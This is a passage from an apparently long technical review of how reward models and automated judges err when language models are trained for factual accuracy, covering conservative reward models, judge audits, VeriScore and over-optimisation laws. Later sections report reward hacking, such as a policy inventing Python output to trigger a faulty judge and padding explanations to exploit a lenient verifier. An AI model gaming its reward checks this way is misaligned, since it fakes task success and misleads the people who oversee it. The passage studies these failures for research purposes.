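2. Use that model to generate responses to a set of task prompts.
3. Label the responses with their true rewards.
4. Train the reward model on the labelled responses, starting from the same pretrained model.

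A model tends to be wrong about things unfamiliar to it. The procedure relies on this tendency, so the developer doesn't need to identify unfamiliar claims or alter any label.

The biography of Varnholt shows why the two models must share a base. Suppose a stronger model was trained on text about her and correctly writes that she was born in 1887. The checker marks the claim as true. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B cannot confirm the date, so it learns from the example that exact dates for obscure botanists tend to be right. If Llama 2 7B writes the biography instead, it has to guess the date. It writes 1891, the checker marks the claim as false, and the reward model learns that such dates tend to be wrong.

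If the source of the training responses has more knowledge than the reward model, the responses will include true claims that the reward model cannot verify, and these raise its fallback score. Kang and colleagues use the term "standard reward model" for one trained on a dataset collected independently of it. Such a model may be cautious, but its training does not ensure this.

The harm done by a conservative reward model also depends on the policy's knowledge. The reward model will reject some true claims because it doesn't recognise them. A policy built from the same pretrained model usually lacks that knowledge too, so it should lose little by leaving those claims out. But a policy with much more knowledge than its reward model would learn to withhold facts it could have stated correctly.

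### Biographies and plots

Kang and colleagues then tested the recipe on two longer tasks, writing a biography of a named person and writing the plot premise of a film or book. The biography task had 104,539 training examples and the plot task had 10,000. The standard reward model learned from responses by GPT-3.5, a larger model from OpenAI, and the conservative one learned from responses by Llama 2 7B to the same prompts. They labelled the facts in both sets of responses with FActScore, and each reward model used 10,000 labelled examples per task.

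Each reward model consisted of two fine-tuned models. The first split a response into atomic facts, and the second predicted whether each fact was true. The response's score was the sum of these verdicts under the +2 and −3 scheme, as in the algebra of claims.

The policies were also Llama 2 7B models, first trained with supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the first sentence of the relevant Wikipedia entry and then with proximal policy optimisation. The two reinforcement learning runs on each task differed only in the reward model.

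Before comparing the policies, Kang and colleagues used both reward models to score held-out responses from the supervised model, the starting point for reinforcement learning. The standard reward model vastly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar prompts, but the conservative one did not.

The policies differed in the same direction. The table gives the average share of true facts in each policy's responses, as Kang and colleagues report in the preprint. The last two columns convert each share s into points per fact under the +2 and −3 scheme, using 5s − 3. The conversion is approximate because responses differ in length.

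| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots | Points per fact, biographies | Points per fact, plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.47 | 0.45 | −0.65 | −0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 | +0.20 | +1.00 |

Kang and colleagues report that the two reinforcement learning policies produced about the same number of true facts, but the conservative one produced far fewer false ones. The conservative policy also produced at least as many true facts as the supervised model, so its higher share of true facts cannot be explained simply by its saying less of everything. If the two reinforcement learning policies produced equal numbers of true facts, their shares imply that the conservative one produced a little over a third fewer false facts in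 biographies and about 70% fewer in plots.

In a sample response about *Sam and Friends*, an unfamiliar title, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model called *Sam and Friends* a series of short films featuring puppets. Kang and colleagues marked "short films" as false, but the policy no longer invented a plot.

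Even training with the standard reward model improved on supervised fine-tuning, by 6 percentage points in biographies and 9 in plots. The reward model's errors on unfamiliar claims reduced the benefit of training but didn't eliminate it, perhaps because it still judged many familiar claims correctly. The experiment is therefore evidence that reward-model hallucinations weaken factuality training, but it doesn't show a policy becoming less accurate than it was at the start.

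The policy trained with the standard reward model still did badly on the true reward, which it was meant to improve. Its facts lost about a third of a point each on average, so it would have scored higher by answering "I don't know", which earns zero.

The KL penalty may account for part of that shortfall, because it kept the policy near the supervised model. Kang and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.5, 500 times the value Chen, Asai and colleagues used for their larger model, although the reward scales differ. In the earlier example of the invented university post, a coefficient of 0.5 would cancel about 0.18 of the 0.2 points gained. With a weaker penalty, the standard reward model might have done more harm. The published results also compare only finished policies, so they don't show whether accuracy peaked and then fell during training.

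### Conservatism or a closer match

One reward model was trained on responses from GPT-3.5 and the other on responses from Llama 2 7B. These responses differ not only in how often their unfamiliar claims are true, but also in their details, phrasing and mistakes. A classifier usually does better on text that resembles its training data, and the policy began as a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. The conservative reward model may therefore have done better partly because its training data was more like the text it had to score. The overestimation test has the same problem, since it used responses from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B.

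The pattern of errors favours conservatism as the explanation. A poor match should make a reward model less accurate, but it doesn't obviously explain why the scores would be too high, or why the errors would grow as prompts become less familiar. The blind-guess hypothesis predicts both effects. The short-answer tests also support it, because the reward models in those tests differed only in the labels on their unfamiliar examples.

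A mismatch could still raise scores in another way. If GPT-3.5's claims were true more often than Llama 2 7B's, a reward model trained on them would learn to predict a higher share of true claims on familiar and obscure subjects alike. The policy results are consistent with this, because the conservative reward model led to fewer false facts at every level of familiarity, while the hypothesis attributes the problem to unfamiliar material. This evidence is weak, however, because the familiarity measure applies to whole prompts, and a well-known person's biography can contain obscure details.

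To distinguish between the explanations, a developer could take the GPT-3.5 responses, remove the true claims that Llama 2 7B cannot confirm, and train a reward model on the rest. The reward model's training text would still differ from the policy's, but most of the unfamiliar examples would now be false. If a policy trained with this reward model did as well as the conservative one, the labels on unfamiliar claims would be the cause.

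A simpler control would keep the standard reward model and raise the penalty for rejected claims from 3 points to, say, 8. If that worked equally well, a developer could get the same benefit without collecting new responses. Kang and colleagues ran neither comparison.

They also had no run trained on the true reward as an upper bound, so we cannot tell how much of the lost training signal the conservative reward model restored. A policy that stated only claims with more than a 60% chance of being true would have an average share of true claims above 0.6. Both conservative policies exceed 0.6, the biography one narrowly, but they could still be stating many claims that are less likely than that to be true.

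FActScore supplied the training labels and also measured the results. Its errors are mostly unsupported facts marked as supported, as Min and colleagues observed with ChatGPT as the checker, so a policy that learned to make such claims would look more accurate than it was. This affects both reinforcement learning policies alike, since both learned from FActScore's labels, so comparing them with each other is more reliable than comparing either with supervised fine-tuning.

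The supervised baseline was probably weak as well. Its training targets were Wikipedia sentences, many about people Llama 2 7B had learned little about. Under the blind-guess account, training on such targets makes a model supply specific details whether or not it has learned them. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning, even with the standard reward model, may have come from undoing this tendency.

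In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) identify another harm from such training. They fine-tuned a small model on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, and its accuracy on other facts it had known before fine-tuning fell about 15 percentage points from its peak. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy held steady.

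Kaplan and colleagues then trained the model on invented facts about places. Training on a million facts about names that resembled those of real cities lowered its accuracy on facts it had already learned by up to 39 points, while a million facts about random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. They consider the result hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural account, in which fine-tuning on new facts trains a model to answer whether or not it has learned the answer.

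Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion doesn't contradict the blind-guess hypothesis, because they measured the loss of facts that a model once knew, while Kang and colleagues studied questions that a model could never answer. Both effects could have lowered the accuracy of the supervised baseline. Interference might also damage a reward model that learns from many unknown facts, which would further handicap the one trained on GPT-3.5's responses. This is a guess, because Kaplan and colleagues did not train reward models.

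The evidence also comes from a narrow setting. The reward-model and long-form experiments all used one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and single-sentence training targets. The table gives one average per method and no spread over repeated runs, so we don't know how much the results vary between random seeds. Kang and colleagues point out that their account covers entirely unfamiliar queries, while many real queries are partly familiar. They also suggest extending the work beyond models fine-tuned for a single task.

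No one seems to have replicated the comparison. The closest later work, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), trained a truthfulness reward model on checked claims from the same base model. It did not compare this reward model with one trained on another model's claims, so its results cannot separate the effect of conservatism from that of a closer match either.

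## Audits of which false claims judges accept

Kang and colleagues chose the training data for both of their reward models, so they could predict roughly how each would err. Developers more often use a judge that someone else built. To learn how it errs, they can audit it by having it score responses whose accuracy they already know and counting its mistakes. An audit doesn't involve a policy, so researchers can compare a hundred or more judges on the same responses. But the error rates apply only to those responses, and a policy in training may write very different ones.

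### Planted errors and natural ones

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models that covers six kinds of task, including factuality. Each of its 475 factuality items has a question from a real chatbot user and four responses, one accurate and three inaccurate. A judge passes an item if it scores the accurate response highest, so a judge guessing at random would pass 25% of items.

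Nine language models wrote the responses, sometimes answering normally and sometimes following an instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each response accurate or inaccurate, and Malik and colleagues used the labels to assemble sets of four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of sets in which Claude's choice disagreed with GPT-4o's labels, and checked some of the rest by hand.

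The items were hardest for reward models when every inaccurate response contained natural errors. There were too few of these items to use alone, so the final set mixes about 44% natural and 56% planted errors.

A likely reason for the difference is that a model told to plant an error could often have given the right answer but alters it, so a reward model with similar knowledge can detect the change. Natural errors tend to occur where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and a reward model with the same gap cannot check them. In one inaccurate benchmark answer, cricketers receive a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which few readers would believe, whereas a wrong birth year for Ilse Varnholt looks as plausible as the right one. Policies in training make natural errors, so an audit built on planted ones will probably make a judge look more reliable than it is.

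The table shows some of the scores that Malik and colleagues report, as percentages. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

| Judge | Type | Factuality | Average of six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, built on Qwen2.5 72B | Language model | 87.2 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model | 82.7 | 76.5 |
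| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language model | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model | 67.4 | 77.7 |

As a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the accurate response only 73% of the time, even though it had picked that response as the most accurate in every item that survived the filtering. The judging task was different, because it had to pick the best response or rate each one from 1 to 10. Tied ratings and random variation between runs may explain part of the drop, but the change of question probably matters too. A judge that can detect an error may still give the response a high score for other qualities.

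Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which helps to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of labels. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 75.4% on factuality when trained on the Tulu preference labels and 62.5% when trained on the Skywork labels. With both sets combined, moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the score from 74.3% to 81.3%. The choice of labels therefore affected the score more than a nearly ninefold increase in model size. Some of the difference between the label sets may be an artefact, because GPT-4o supplied the Tulu preferences and also labelled the benchmark's factuality items.

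These scores may be weak evidence of how judges perform on unfamiliar inputs. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both lack information about a botanist, they are more likely to disagree about her biography, which removes the item. The remaining items probably over-represent facts that both models have information about, whereas the reward-model errors in Kang and colleagues' experiment grew as prompts became less familiar.

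### What a benchmark score predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several responses and the reward model selects one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance when each reward model chose among 16 responses. Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality was the most predictive.

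The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues ran proximal policy optimisation with 17 reward models, starting from a Tulu 3 model that averaged 54.1 on nine general tasks. Nine reward models that scored between about 50 and 69 on the benchmark all raised the policy's average to around 60. Three that scored higher, between 69 and 73, raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4. These three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same Llama 3.1 base model as the policy but was fine-tuned separately. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those in the reinforcement learning run also did worse.

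Neither mismatch explains why Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model beat the standard one, because both reward models were built on the policy's base model and trained on the same prompts. Malik and colleagues' results are a reason not to choose a factuality judge from a leaderboard alone, but their nine tasks measured general ability, so the results may not hold for factuality training.

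Another test used 977 prompts answered by eight models. Reward models ranked responses from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models did. This preference should mostly cancel out within a group of drafts from one policy, because it raises every draft's score by a similar amount. It could still distort training when a judge compares the policy's draft with another model's.

### Confident wording

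Judges can also favour responses that state their claims firmly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) reported that the reward models used in chatbot training preferred responses that expressed high confidence, regardless of their quality. The study tested reward models from that time, so the size of the bias may differ in current ones.

Such a bias makes a policy less likely to express uncertainty. Suppose one draft gives Varnholt's birth year as 1891 and another gives it as probably around 1890. Both may rest on the same weak evidence, but a judge with this bias scores the first higher, and training makes the firmer wording more common. If firm wording earned one extra point per claim under the +2 and −3 scheme, an otherwise accurate judge would give a positive expected reward to any claim with more than a 40% chance of being true, instead of 60%.

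This is a fault in what the judge learned to reward, so it differs from a reward-model hallucination, and documents about Varnholt would not fix it. The two faults may still compound each other on obscure subjects, where a reward model has little information to offset the effect of the wording.

### Rules that reject and language models that accept

RewardBench 2 measures whether a judge ranks an accurate response above inaccurate ones, but not whether it tends to accept or reject too much. Gupta and Joshi compiled error rates that show this, and the table gives the clearest of them.

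| Judge | Material | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rule | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B reward model | Correct answers and artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak rubric judge | Medical answers | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak rubric judge | Science answers | 19.8% | 4.4% |

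The figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, come originally from Cai and colleagues and show the usual pattern. A rule that compares final answers seldom accepts a wrong one, but it may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 answers that a rule had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Language-model judges handle unusual formats better, but they tend to accept wrong answers. Some approve answers that are empty or contain only a generic opening phrase.

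The rubric judges, which mark a response against a list of criteria, are also too lenient. Their error rates measure disagreement with a panel of stronger language models, so they leave out mistakes that the whole panel shares.

The pattern has exceptions. The AceMath reward model rejected almost two-fifths of correct answers and accepted only about 2% of wrong ones. But the wrong answers in that test had planted errors, and if reward models catch these more easily than natural errors, as Malik and colleagues found, its false-acceptance rate on natural errors could be much higher. Some fixed rules tend to accept wrong answers because they test only part of what matters. For example, a program can pass its unit tests and still contain a fault that no test covers. When a language model wrote the tests, however, they mostly rejected correct programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a judge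 errs towards accepting or rejecting depends on what it checks and who built it, rather than on whether it is a rule or a model.

Under the +2 and −3 scheme, a claim has a positive expected reward from an accurate judge when its chance of being true is above 60%. That threshold would be 53% for a fact judge with the language model's error rates on MATH-500, and 67% for one with the error rates of the answer-matching rule. In training for mathematics, the choice of judge mattered more than these small differences might suggest. Cai and colleagues got worse average results with a language-model judge than with a rule for all four models they trained.

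These rates may not apply to factuality. Judges in mathematics usually see a reference answer, so most of their mistakes come from comparing it incorrectly with the answer they are grading. A reward model scoring Varnholt's biography has no reference, so it also makes mistakes because of gaps in its knowledge, which the mathematics rates hardly measure.

Using several judges gives less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading language models made such similar mistakes that their verdicts were worth about two independent votes. Models trained on overlapping text are also likely to lack information about the same obscure people.

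### A fact checker that rejects too much

VeriScore, which checks each claim against web search results, makes the opposite mistake from most language-model judges. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited it by hand as part of a larger reproduction study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They drew 200 claims from biographies and 100 from answers to other factual requests, half accepted by VeriScore and half rejected. Two of the researchers independently labelled every claim without seeing VeriScore's verdict. They read the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results for each claim, and counted it as supported only if the evidence backed every part of it, including names and dates.

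The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled. On the 203 claims where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Both annotators also judged that 24 of the 300 extracted statements were not claims.

These percentages describe VeriScore's verdicts, but they also give rough error rates for supported and unsupported claims in a typical biography. The untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, made an average of 27.6 checkable claims per biography, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0. If the audit's percentages apply to these claims, about 0.4 of the accepted claims lack support and 5.5 of the 15.6 rejected claims have it. VeriScore would then accept about 3% of unsupported claims and reject about 32% of supported ones. Under the +2 and −3 scheme, a claim would need roughly an 87% chance of being supported for its expected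 reward to be positive. This calculation probably overstates VeriScore's accuracy, because it uses only the claims on which the annotators agreed, and these are probably easier to judge.

VeriScore leans towards false rejection because it accepts a claim only when it finds supporting evidence. It rejects a claim when evidence is missing or ambiguous, just as it does when evidence contradicts the claim. The audit misses some of the resulting errors because the annotators judged the evidence rather than the truth of the claim, and they also counted a claim as unsupported when the evidence was inconclusive. If Varnholt's work on mosses appears only in a printed Danish journal, VeriScore will reject the claim about it and the annotators will agree. VeriScore's false-rejection rate, measured against the truth, is therefore probably higher than 32%.

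Verdicts also depend heavily on which source the checker uses. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's average factual precision fell from 35% to 14%. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

This kind of checker probably rejects more true claims about more obscure subjects, because fewer pages mention them. On those subjects, it should affect a policy much as Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model does.

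VeriScore does not check whether a claim is relevant, so a true statement about mosses in general would earn credit in Varnholt's biography. Amatya and colleagues tested a language model as a relevance filter. Where the annotators agreed, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed, so adding it would cause more false rejections.

### How error rates change with the policy's output

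An audit measures a judge on fixed responses, but training changes what the policy writes, and that can change how many errors the judge catches. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge their own and one another's answers. When the writers were more capable, judges accepted nearly all of their right answers but caught fewer of their wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to weak models making more surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, which judges can spot easily.

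Gupta and Joshi report that one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger, so its false-acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%. Its Youden's index would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.17 even if it had accepted every right answer. The answers came from different models, not from one model during training, so the result shows only that such a shift is possible.

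Reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of shift without making the policy more capable. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of invented birth years and 80% of invented university posts. If the starting model invents equal numbers of each, an audit will find a false-acceptance rate of 50%. An invented detail then loses half a point on average under the +2 and −3 scheme, so the judge appears to discourage invention. But an invented post gains a point on average and an invented birth year loses two, so training favours the posts. Once posts make up 90% of the inventions, the false-acceptance rate is 74% and the average invention gains 0.7 points, even though the judge scores every claim as it did before.

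Gupta and Joshi report one case in which a weak judge marked medical answers against rubrics during training, and the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. A set of programming tests accepted some wrong programs, but these false acceptances did not become more common over 800 training steps, apparently because the policy found no way to produce more of them.

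An audit before training therefore poorly predicts the judge's error rates later in training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections on the policy's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training. For factuality, also grouping claims by how obscure their subjects are would make the results more informative, because an average can hide poor performance on obscure subjects.

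## Over-optimisation and its repair where the true reward is known

A judge's error rate before training doesn't show whether the policy will end up more accurate or less. To find out, researchers have to track the true reward alongside the judge's score during training. Nobody can do this exactly for biographies, because the checkers that measure factuality make mistakes too, as Amatya and colleagues found with VeriScore.

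Researchers therefore use tasks where they can compute the true reward, such as arithmetic and programming, or use a large reward model as a substitute for it. They train a policy on a flawed judge's scores and measure the true reward separately. Most of these experiments use mathematics, code or general preferences, and none of the training runs below uses a judge that scores facts from memory. The experiments show how a given pattern of errors affects a policy, but not which errors a fact judge makes.

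### The over-optimisation curve

The usual design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which replaced human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true reward. Gao and colleagues used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

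During reinforcement learning the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations. α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their data, and they note that it probably fails when the policy is still very close to the starting model.

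Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 = 1, so d is about 2.72 and the KL divergence is about 7.4. The gain returns to zero where log d = α/β = 2, at a KL divergence of about 55.

| KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.12 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | −1.51 |

The curve is flat around its peak and falls steeply later. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. On this curve, a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would have lost its whole gain by about step 2,700.

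Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all sizes, so the improvement came from a smaller β. If β fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak would move to a KL divergence of 20 and the best gain would rise from 1.36 to 1.79. More labels helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

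The KL penalty did not improve the best gold score in these experiments. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without it had the same gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The proxy score is still rising when the gold score peaks, so it doesn't show a developer when to stop.

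They also show that independent noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, which must come from errors of some other kind. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are both normally distributed, a higher proxy score always goes with a higher true reward on average. The noise only makes the gain in true reward smaller than the gain in proxy score. If the reward and noise have equal variances, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy score.

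### How much optimisation the labels support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The formula comes from a simple selection problem in which each response's true reward is a random draw from a normal distribution. The best of n draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations. A divergence of K lets the policy pick the best of about e^K responses, but only if the labels rank them. With M labels, going beyond a divergence of about log M adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimisation, so a developer should let the KL budget grow with log M.

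That growth is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so if the gain were proportional to √log M, 500 times as many labels would raise it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, but plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so their results don't show at what divergence a reinforcement learning run should stop.

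The full bound replaces log M with log(1 + 2pM), where p, the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt, represents how well labels carry over between prompts. This carry-over may matter a great deal for facts, because labels on other people's biographies contain little information about Ilse Varnholt's birth year. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3 when p is 1 and 0.5 when p is one in a million. The model is too stylised for these figures to be predictions, but they suggest why more labels might improve a judge's assessment of style much faster than its assessment of facts about obscure people.

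### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, each scored by three unit tests. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result in a random share of the response groups. They drew new random errors each time a prompt came up again, and evaluated the trained policy using the correct test results.

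The policy's programs scored 0.487 on average before training and 0.890 after training with correct results. With the results reversed in up to 20% of groups, the final score stayed within one percentage point of 0.890. It fell by 2 points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40% and above. These are averages over three to six runs, and the uncertainty is larger than one point. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

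Reversing a whole group reverses every comparison in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p. When p is 20%, the average advantage has the correct sign and 60% of its correct size, and when p is 50%, it is zero.

Errors affecting individual responses did more harm than errors affecting whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for 10% of individual responses, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups at the same rate. Individual reversals change which response looks best within a group. They also change the standard deviation that group relative policy optimisation divides by, so the average advantage is no longer a scaled copy of the correct one.

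Gupta and Joshi report similar tolerance of reward errors in mathematics. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, and its MATH-500 score rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts only slower learning at that error rate.

Slower learning can still reduce final accuracy if training stops at a fixed step. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² over training time t if the judge never rejects a right answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. Late in training, cutting this share tenfold would mean training for about three times as long in the first case and ten times as long in the second.

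### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on sums with several decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems after 500 training steps.

| Error built into the judge | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
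| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The 85.6% and 0.6% in the Qwen column come from separate training runs. The "python" run started at about 20%, so training against its judge destroyed an ability the model already had. The policy learned to write something like a Python program and make up its output, rather than simply inserting the word into good answers. "Certainly" did less harm because the policy could open with it and still do the sum correctly.

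A judge's error rate did not reliably predict whether it would be harmless or disastrous in training. One judge rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all the correct ones, but Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning. Two other judges accepted answers close to the correct one. The first accepted errors in either direction and the second in only one, so the second accepted half the range of wrong answers. Training with the second judge still gave worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the judge's errors all pushed the policy the same way. A fact judge that accepts exaggeration but catches understatement could have a similar effect.

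The policy also has to find the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty judge did not harm it. When the judge accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not fully collapse.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors in a real set of programming tests, unlike Egashira and colleagues, who designed theirs. The original tests have about three checks per problem and accept some wrong programs every time. Zhang trained five policies on those tests and five on an extended set with about 105 checks per problem, running each for 400 steps from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zhang then scored all ten policies on held-out problems with extended tests.

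The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the extended tests because the judge's errors inflated the score, but the policies' accuracy did not measurably differ. On held-out problems, the policies trained on the extended tests were 0.20 points more accurate (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the rest failed because of faults in the extended tests or their inputs, or because they hit a time limit. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong program. When a group contained both a correct program and a wrong one that passed the tests, both earned the same reward, so the update did not favour either one.

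The average may hide some damage from training on the original tests. On held-out problems where those tests were prone to accept wrong programs, the policies trained on the extended tests finished 1.6 points ahead. Zhang found this in a post hoc analysis, and it did not replicate clearly in two other model families. The models were also small, and the training runs were short.

### Errors shared across prompts

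Training against a judge that accepts some wrong answers doesn't necessarily increase their share of the answers it accepts. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Right answers and accepted wrong answers get the same score r, so the ratio between their probabilities stays fixed. If a model starts with 30% right answers, 10% accepted wrong ones and 60% rejected ones, then with a very weak penalty it ends with 75% right and 25% accepted wrong. Accuracy and the share of accepted errors both grow by a factor of 2.5.

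Actual training differs from this ideal because all prompts share the same parameters, so an update for one prompt changes the answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this effect with a tiny model that multiplies single digits. There were only 64 problems with 100 possible answers each, so they could compute the probability of every answer at every step. The judge accepted the right answer to each problem and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the false-acceptance rate.

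Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong on average. When each wrong answer was acceptable for only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5% and the policy reached 97.4% accuracy. When the same wrong answer was acceptable for every problem, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. Training on one problem changes a wrong answer's probability on all problems, raising it if the answer is accepted and lowering it if the answer is rejected. This effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

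Wider sharing of the error led to more accepted wrong answers at every learning rate at which training converged, but the size of the effect varied. With the widely shared error, nine of the ten runs ended with between 2% and 22% of accepted answers wrong, and one ended with 56%. The learning rate determined whether the average finished above or below its starting value.

This result bears on how a reward model handles people it has no information about. If it wrongly accepts 1891 as Varnholt's birth year, it will reward that answer on few other prompts, but if it accepts a university post for any obscure botanist, it will reward the same habit on many. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis implies the second kind of error, because their reward model gives all unfamiliar claims roughly the same score. However, Li and colleagues used a model with about 100,000 parameters, and nobody has measured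 this effect in factuality training.

### Padding under an exact oracle

Most of these tasks have one right answer, whereas a biography makes many claims. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a closer analogue from access-control rules, which allow or block an action depending on ten features, such as the user's role or the tool requested. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Because the rules cover only 124,416 possible situations, a program could work out exactly which features mattered.

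The true reward was the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall (the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation included), minus penalties for excess length or a wrong decision. One faulty judge checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones.

Training on the exact reward raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.871. When the policy was trained on the faulty judge's score instead, that proxy score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, and one late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. If all three were among the eight, its precision was 0.375 and its recall 1, which gives a harmonic mean of about 0.55.

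A second judge, which ignored precision altogether, led to the same padding, with a proxy score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. The algebra of summed claims predicts this behaviour when false claims earn points. These judges failed to penalise padding because they had no rule against it, whereas a fact judge may fail to penalise a claim because it lacks the relevant information.

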